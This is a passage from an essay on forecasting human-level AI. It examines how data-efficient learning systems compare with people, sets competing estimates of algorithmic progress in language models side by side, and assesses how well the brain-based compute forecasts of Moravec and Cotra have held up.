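Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did roughly the reverse by giving a program some of the assumptions people have. Their system, EMPA, starts with general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It works out the rules of a new game as a short program, then explores and plans by running that program as a simulation. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people, within minutes of play.

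A commenter on Knoche's post objected that EMPA doesn't use deep learning, so its success can't show that deep learning is efficient. Another replied that the result still matters because it suggests that people learn quickly because of their prior assumptions, not an unusual learning algorithm. The reply is reasonable for these games, but the researchers wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand and gave it a list of objects, so it didn't have to find them in an image. Nobody knows how to write down equally useful assumptions about the whole world, and a machine that had to learn them might need most of the data that having them would save.

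Language models get their assumptions from training. Knoche points out that a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming tool after reading its manual once. This counts against Patel's claim that every extra skill takes enormous amounts of data. But learning this way doesn't help with skills that need long practice, and it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model loses what it learned once the text leaves its context.

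People also choose what to learn next. In theory, a learner that always asks the most useful question can need exponentially less data, which would be enough to explain the whole gap. Branwen doubts that children learn this way, because they will watch the same video hundreds of times. When his family got its first Mario game, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit to hear the sound effects.

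### Learning by imagined practice

A learner with little real experience can also practise in simulation. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then tries out actions in that model. Knoche thinks the brain does something similar and that language models lack this ability.

His main example is EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that predicts the results of several actions before each move and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes past games with its improved model to learn more from them. It plays 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real experience in each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, its mean score is 2.43 and its median is 1.29.

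The scores behind the mean vary widely between games. Knoche reports that EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored 112,000 points in Crazy Climber, where the human player scored 36,000, but only 100 in Private Eye, where the human scored about 70,000. It tends to fail when rewards are rare and a player has to explore a large area, which is where human assumptions about doors, clues and enemies help most. The program is good evidence that deep learning can master fast, simple games with little real practice.

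Dreamer 4, from 2025, applies the same idea to Minecraft, a much larger game. It learned from 2,500 hours of recordings and practised only in its own simulation of the game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the actual game during training, and it outperformed earlier systems that had used a hundred times as much data.

Byrnes objects that this kind of practice isn't relevant to a comparison with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from about 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. When people imagine or remember something, they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined experience replaces real experience instead of multiplying it.

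A commenter asked whether people might run most of these simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible. There is some evidence of fast replay in animals. When a rat rests, neurons in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory, repeat the activity of a recent run in perhaps a twentieth of the time. If a human brain replayed the day at that speed throughout eight hours of sleep, it would replay 160 hours of experience, ten times what it gained while awake. That would be useful, but explaining a gap of 10⁵ would take far faster simulation, which nobody has observed.

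Byrnes argues that no known general algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, as a teenager does. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He also denies that he ever based his argument on comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's millions of miles.

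Knoche replies that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, but concedes that some ideas are missing, particularly about learning a world model that transfers to new tasks. He gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving and with a few standard additions, could drive as well as a person. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times a teenager's lessons but a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If this speculative estimate is right, most of the gap in driving comes from the size of the model and what the teenager already knows.

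### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

BabyLM tests data efficiency more directly by giving models about as much language as a child gets. The rules in Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, allow 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. In most cases, a model may go through its text up to ten times.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the organisers' most recent full results. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the baseline, GPT-BERT, which had won the year before. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the winning entry averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, the best GPT-BERT averaged 57.3, so ten times as much text added less than six points.

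The models learned grammar far better than anything else. Some did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. They fell short of people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, and scored only a few points above the 50 percent expected from guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the circuits for this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the word limit. Wilcox et al. (2025) similarly concluded from the first round that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

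Results from 2026 look much the same. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 percent as of 6 May. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that ran its own research project for the 10-million-word track and took first place in September with 42.25. That figure averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts people's reading times, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. The leading models scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, but only 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5.

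The competition has also tested one of Frank's explanations, that children learn from people who respond to them. In the 2025 round, models could get feedback from a larger teacher model. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry using this feedback outperformed the models that learned only from reading text. This is weak evidence against Frank's explanation, because a teacher model that grades stories is a poor substitute for a parent talking with a child about the things around them.

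BabyLM limits the training data, but its results reveal little about what more computation could do with the same data. The version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in training, including repeats. By the rule of thumb, this took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOPs by the age of 13, about 350,000 times as many. The organisers chose not to limit computation partly because entries were unlikely to use more than a child does. The models' failures could therefore be due to their small size and brief training as well as to a shortage of words.

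### Less data could mean less computation or more

By the rule of thumb that training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, a machine with a person's data efficiency would need very little compute to train if the number of parameters and the work done on each token stayed the same. The table assumes a new method that needs 2 × 10⁸ tokens, about what a person hears and reads by adulthood. In the last row, the machine processes a thousand variations of each token, for example by imagining or rewriting what it has read.

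| Parameters | Uses of each token | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10¹⁰, as in LLaMA-3 70B | 1 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 × 10¹⁴, as in Cotra's brain-sized network | 1 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

Training LLaMA-3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The same reduction in data could therefore cut training compute by a factor of 75,000 or increase it by a factor of 57.

Some known methods of saving data also save computation, while others require more of it. Knoche describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on moving grid patterns before showing it any text. To predict what came next, the model had to work out the hidden rule behind each pattern. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, saving both data and computation. Another method trains a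 model to write new documents related to those it already has. It recovered up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but searching for related documents and writing new ones took considerable extra computation.

Knoche expects the second kind to become more common as researchers use up the easy improvements. He thinks training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could supply. Byrnes answers that his low estimate depends mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, not on data efficiency. Knoche's examples concern existing methods, so they don't rule out the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes expects.

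Companies have had little reason to close the gap where data is plentiful, because fresh text has usually cost them less than the computation needed to learn more from old text. Patel adds that a company can spread the cost of one inefficient training run over billions of uses, which would be impossible with a human student. AI can therefore become very capable at common office tasks while still needing much more data than people do to learn them. The gap matters more in work where examples are scarce or every job is different.

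## How fast software reduces the computation needed

The halving times that Cotra assumed for software mean that the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. Researchers who have tried to measure the rate mostly find it faster, but their central estimates range from a factor of about 1.6 to 60 a year. Some of that spread is statistical error, and the rest arises because the researchers use "algorithmic progress" to refer to different things.

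### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose one developer trains a model, and a second developer uses a newer method to get the same result with less computation. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the computation falls. If the gain is 3, the second developer needs a third as many FLOPs. "Method" covers everything except the amount of computation: the network's design, the training procedure, how the computation is divided between parameters and data and, in most measurements, the data itself.

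Researchers long treated this gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function, f(C), such that

A with C FLOPs performs as well as A′ with C/f(C) FLOPs

The gain may depend on C because some methods make better use of extra computation than others. In many experiments, a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the computation:

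avoidable error = a × C^(−α)

If two methods have the same exponent, the newer one reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. If the new exponent β is larger than the old exponent α, f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an older network design and 0.093 for a newer one. With those values, f grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in C.

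The function can also be undefined, because method A may stop improving before it matches the performance of A′, however much computation it uses.

### Four measurements

The simplest way to measure the gain from better software is to fix a target and track how much computation later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 a year, or half about every 15 months. But the target was easy by 2019, and a network that reaches it with less computation may not have the same advantage on harder problems.

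For language models, the best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its parameters, its data and its date. Whatever the date explained, they counted as software. They found that the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year, and put the total gain at about 22,000. (Spread over eleven full years, 22,000 is about 2.5 a year.)

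In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, gives a very wide 95 percent range for that rate, from 1.5 to 64 a year. He also accepts an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software, but those with the most computation often have the best methods too, so the effects of computation and software can be mistaken for each other. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and says it could mean that the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower than estimated.

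Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid part of this problem. They worked in three steps:

1. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. A model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty.
2. They estimated how much capability extra computation buys when the software stays the same. For this they used families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes, and fitted capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. The average k was 0.168.
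3. They used this k to work out b, the quality of the software, for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Step 2 is the weak point because only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each. LLaMA 2 alone gives a rate of 4 a year, LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the range across all three families is 1 to 50. The smaller k is, the less of the observed improvement the calculation attributes to computation and the more it attributes to software.

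The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten common tests. At each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60.

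Such lines can rest on very few models. Epoch AI notes that at one level of capability, the method gives a 30,000-fold fall in the compute needed per year. In an extreme case it describes, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, it would come to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. AI methods did not improve that much, because the saving arose from one company using more training compute than another needed. MIRI itself expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

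### Catching up and pushing ahead

MIRI deliberately measured the rate of catching up, which is how fast the computation needed for a capability falls once some model has shown that the capability is possible. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will first match people needs the rate at the frontier, which is how fast better software raises the best performance achievable with a given amount of computation. The two rates can differ greatly because a developer who is catching up has help that the leader didn't have.

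The most important help is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, a Google language model, and took about 3 percent of the computation to train. The usual way of counting treats that as a gain of more than thirtyfold. But this leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which could not itself have been trained this way. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, whereas MIRI kept them. Keeping them is correct for estimating how soon a small company could copy a dangerous model, but it makes progress look too fast in a forecast of the first human-level machine.

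The studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study measured only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI lists an estimate that, at least on science and mathematics tests, training the first models to reason in this way improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. These models also generated far more tokens for each answer, so they took more computation to run, which offset part of the saving in training. MIRI included the benefit of these later stages but mostly counted only the computation used in pretraining.

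The estimate also depends on the task used to measure progress. Predicting text is a narrow but stable target. Test scores are closer to what people want from a model, but developers may train for the tests. According to Epoch AI, Cotra had lowered her own estimate of software progress partly because engineers improve fastest at whatever they measure.

Ho's best guess is that, counting all stages of training, software has recently reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He says this guess could easily change. He also doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such a rate. At 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, in 2019, but the two designs are not very different.

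### Taking a modern model apart

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error.

The largest reduction in computation from a single component, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimizer, the rule for turning errors into corrections, reduced computation by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its inputs, by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the corrections during training made less than 5 percent difference.

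These gains also did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.55, the product of the separate effects, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T Ford engine in a modern car. The engine would work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

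They then compared the modern model with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. The separate effects multiplied together gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and designs that use only part of the network for each token raises this to about 76 times. The 2024 study's total of 22,000 times is still 290 times larger.

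### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues propose that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million parameters up to between 20 and 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of computation. The Transformer's error fell faster as computation increased. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and this rose to 29 times at a lower error. The curve for an early-style Transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the curve for the modern one (0.089 compared with 0.093), so the later refinements reduced the computation needed by a roughly constant factor.

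A second gain also grows with scale, but for a different reason. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on more parameters and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study corrected this balance in 2022. Developers could benefit without inventing a new network, and they gained more on larger runs because the earlier advice wasted more computation there. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the Chinchilla balance gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

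They extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla's division between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, better tokens or many small improvements outside the study. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, however, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of hardware doubling every two years.

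So developers who used more computation each year also got more from a method they already had. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) gives an example in which everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual way of measuring progress would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 40 percent a year, even though the algorithms had not changed.

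The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

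### Extrapolating from small models

The evidence for this account comes from very small models. By Epoch AI's count, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and at less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the estimate a lot. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still agree with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain falls to 485 or rises to about 36,000.

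A revision of the study changed the total by a similar amount. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, quotes the earlier version's gain of 21,400, almost exactly what the 2024 study had found. The later version's gain is 3,360, so the earlier close match was partly luck. In both versions, though, most of the gain comes from the same two changes, and this also holds when Gundlach and colleagues vary the exponents.

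The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the difference, and they note that researchers long considered the simplest optimizer much worse than the modern one for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, the experiments may have understated the Transformer's practical advantage, because much of it comes from long texts and they used passages of only 128 tokens.

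Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than they claim. They assumed that using only part of the network for each token reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs in the other. In both studies the savings grew with computation, so neither supports a constant factor. This growth also means that the two studies disagree by far more than a factor of 3 at the same scale, since the higher figure is for the smaller scale.

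Scale dependence can't explain all of the progress. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### How much of the gain is data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages, but now they filter and rewrite the text, generate more of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. They also pay for data. Epoch AI, which recounts Millidge's argument, notes that the data company Surge AI had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Comparisons between models support his view only weakly. Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 2025, has a design close to that of Meta's LLaMA 2, from 2023, and does far better on tests, but Alibaba also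 trained it on about eighteen times as many tokens.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of training recipes and training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text while keeping the recipe fixed reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12. Changing the recipe while keeping the text fixed reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Both figures are for 10¹⁹ FLOPs and ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

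Using the newest recipe and the newest text together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. If the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 were independent, together they would have reduced computation by a factor of 44, about three times as much. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But given the smaller combined saving in computation, the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among network components seems to extend to data.

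The result for data depends heavily on the tests. The Pile, a collection that adds scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions to web pages, did much worse than the 2019 text, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Pile's additions are of little use for answering general questions in plain English, but they would presumably help more on a programming test.

Careful selection probably also matters less for large models. A small network can store so little that its training text must be chosen carefully, but a large one can be trained on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, concludes that filtering helps at small scales and that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that most of the collections they compared are selections from the same store of web pages,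 so developers can't repeat this improvement indefinitely. They did not test text written by models or by paid experts.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach objects that some gains credited to better data come from using data better. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 100 billion he believes OpenAI used. But OpenAI probably went through a small collection about ten times, while Karpathy used only fresh text and divided his computation more sensibly between parameters and data. Gundlach guesses that the quality of the text alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. The test also involves everyday completions, which Karpathy's educational web pages may have suited unusually well.

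Gundlach estimated how much of the gain remains when the training data stays the same, using results from a public contest. Entrants compete to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as quickly as possible. They all use the same text, and each record comes with its code and training history. He estimates the total gain at a factor of about 30. Since the starting point resembles a 2019 model, he spreads this over the seven years to 2026 and gets a factor of 1.6 a year. But the contest began only in 2024, and a factor of 30 in two years would be more than 5 a year. Entrants may have found improvements in those two years that nobody had looked for earlier, or they may have tuned their programs to one small problem. The contest's founder says some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

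### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes divides software progress in language models since 2018 into five kinds. The first is improvements to the learning method. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these have cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. The second allows models to handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third makes programs run faster on particular chips. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth gives models new abilities, through changes such as training them to follow instructions, reason at length or understand images, and he thinks efficiency is the wrong measure for these.

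Byrnes argues that the third kind of improvement, keeping chips busier, has a ceiling, because a chip cannot do useful work more than 100 percent of the time. It is also easy to count twice. If a company that keeps its chips 60 percent busy buys more of them, communication delays might lower the figure to 40 percent until its engineers restore it to 60. The engineers have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who already assumed the new chips would be 60 percent busy would be counting it twice by adding it. Byrnes suspects a similar error in the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

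Byrnes checked his accounting against nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, or 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of four factors:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (faster programs) × 8 (better data) = 600

The check is weaker than it looks, because Byrnes chose most of the factors himself so that they would multiply to the measured total, and other choices would fit equally well. He says he is far from an expert and has never trained a language model. After readers pointed out omissions, he raised his factor for the learning method from 3–5 to 10. Gundlach's figure from the training contest is higher still, at 30, although it applies to one small model. Both men rely on published methods, but the leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so Amodei may know of improvements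 that outsiders can't count.

Byrnes is probably right that continual improvements in learning algorithms don't explain the very fast rates. In every experiment that holds the data and scale fixed, the computation needed falls by less than a factor of 2 a year. The faster rates come from comparing finished models, which also differ in their data, the size of the training run and how much they were trained on other models' outputs.

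### What the rates mean for a brain comparison

In the basic forecasting model, the software gain and the computation requirement have to refer to the same methods. Cotra estimated her requirements for the methods of 2020, when leading developers already used Transformers. A forecaster who applies the 2024 study's rate of threefold a year to her estimates therefore counts the switch to Transformers twice. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, removing the factor of 352 for early Transformers leaves a gain of less than tenfold by 2023, some of which came before 2020. Better data and later stages of training would add to that gain.

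A saving measured on today's models may also be a poor guide to the saving on a run a million times larger. Cotra's medians begin at 10²⁸ FLOPs, far above any run in these studies. By the formula for the Chinchilla correction, a change that cuts computation by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets would cut it by a factor of about 11,000 at 10³⁰ FLOPs. Cotra's estimate would not fall by that much, because she had assumed a balance between data and parameters somewhere between the old advice and the new.

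Even if the scale made no difference, the uncertainty about the yearly rate would be about as large as the uncertainty about the brain. The table extends each rate for ten years, though none of these researchers predicts that the rates will last that long.

| Source | Comparison | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and text | 1.57 | 90 |
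| Gundlach | One small model, fixed text | 1.6 | 110 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on photographs | 1.7 | 220 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs to Transformers, growing budgets | 2.1 | 1,700 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 3 | 59,000 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many tests, most capable models | 6 | 6 × 10⁷ |
| MIRI | Many tests, catching up | 16 to 60 | 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁷ |

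At the fastest rate, ten years of software improvements would cover the entire gap of seventeen orders of magnitude between Cotra's figures for a human lifetime and for evolution. At the slowest rate, they would cover two orders of magnitude. MIRI's rate doesn't apply here because nobody has yet built a human-level system to catch up with. Even without it, the results after a decade differ by almost six orders of magnitude.

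All but one of these rates concern language models, and they apply only to things such models can already do. Researchers can measure how much less computation it now takes to answer examination questions at a given standard because both old and new models can answer some of them. There is no comparable figure for learning an unfamiliar job over several months or handling objects as well as a child. If the methods of 2020 could never have produced such a skill, its compute-equivalent gain is undefined, and so is the computation requirement that a forecaster would divide by that gain. The rates for photographs and text already differ, so there is little reason to expect the rate for dexterity to match either.

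Most of the rates also describe the computation needed to train a model, whereas an estimate of the brain in FLOP/s corresponds to the computation needed to run one. Byrnes cites a study by Gundlach and others that found that the computation needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. He attributes most of this to distillation. If he is right, that computation falls quickly only after someone has trained a larger model with the same ability, so the threefold rate is of little help in predicting when a model will first reach that ability.

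The Transformer's history supports Yudkowsky's doubt that a steady yearly factor can represent a change of method. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about six relative to the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so in small experiments it would have looked like a useful refinement. At 2023 budgets, the estimated factor was in the hundreds. A forecaster in 2016 could not have derived either number, even from careful measurements of how fast LSTMs were improving. Spread over a decade, the change looks like smooth growth only because budgets happened to grow smoothly after it.

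Byrnes sees some support for his own forecast in this history. Researchers seem to have come within about a factor of ten of the Transformer's current efficiency almost as soon as they invented the design, and he expects the same to happen with the brain-like algorithm he thinks is still undiscovered. He admits that one design is weak evidence for a general rule. Researchers also took five years to notice that they were dividing computation badly between parameters and data, and they noticed only once training runs were large enough for the mistake to matter.

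## How forecasts built on brain comparisons have fared

Moravec's hardware forecast is easy to test because it has no term for software. He named a price and a speed, so we can check when a buyer could get that speed for that price, and whether computers had human abilities by then. Cotra's forecast has more parts, and some have been much more accurate than others.

### Moravec's $1,000 computer

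In the 1998 paper, Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. Grace converted this speed into FLOPs with a formula that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to existing computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card, has almost exactly that rated speed and went on sale in September 2020 for $699. Counting one instruction as one FLOP raises the requirement to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which the RTX 5090 reached in January 2025 at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. By either count, the hardware arrived about when Moravec had predicted, and the more cautious dates he gave in 2009 were too late.

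The dates he forecast in 1988 for reaching 10¹³ operations per second were also too late. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Apple desktop computers in 2003 for about $5 million. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, and a $699 graphics card did so in 2017.

These successes need some qualification. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, while Moravec counted the instructions of general-purpose processors. He also estimated that the brain has 100 million megabytes of memory, about ten thousand times as much as the RTX 3080.

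Nobody who bought an RTX 3080 in 2020 could make it do a person's job, because nobody had the program. Training even LLaMA-3 70B on one of these cards would have taken about 6,700 years at full speed. Moravec's estimate of the compute needed to run such a program looks better. Once trained, LLaMA-3 70B needs about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, which is roughly half the card's rated speed, although the model is far too big for the card's memory.

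Moravec's forecasts for robots have done worse than his forecasts for chips. In the 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 robots the size of people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Companies had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by then, but no machine on sale did that range of chores. His date for a robot with human intellectual abilities is 2040, which hasn't arrived yet.

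In 2015, Grace calculated that since about 2009, running a computer that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had cost less than paying a person $100 an hour. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. Anyone sure that computers had passed the brain's level without such a revolution could therefore rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

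That is uncertain because other estimates of the brain's computing power are much higher. Grace also priced three estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom of the computing power needed to imitate the brain at increasing levels of detail: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. In 2015 these would have cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If prices kept falling tenfold every four years, such machines would become competitive with the $100-an-hour person between 2027 and 2055. Someone who believes that hardware alone determines when human-level AI arrives can therefore still claim that the hardware hasn't arrived, but only by rejecting Moravec's lower estimate.

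### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra accurately forecast the physical compute used in the largest training runs. She expected the most expensive run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy four times as many FLOPs as in 2020, which implies a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶. Her 2025 figure suggests that she foresaw spending on about the scale that followed ChatGPT, although some readers have excused her late median on the ground that nobody in 2020 could have done so.

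Her software assumption was much less accurate. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the growth that she and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected with Epoch AI's figures for actual growth. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with a factor of about 1.3 from software, which implies about 2.8 from physical computation. Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6 from physical computation and 3.0 from software (with rounding).

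Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover it is 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth):

- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years, or 2042 for a forecast that starts in 2020.
- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years, or 2032.

Correcting only the physical growth would shorten the wait from 22 years to 18, and correcting only the software would shorten it to 13, so software accounts for most of the error.

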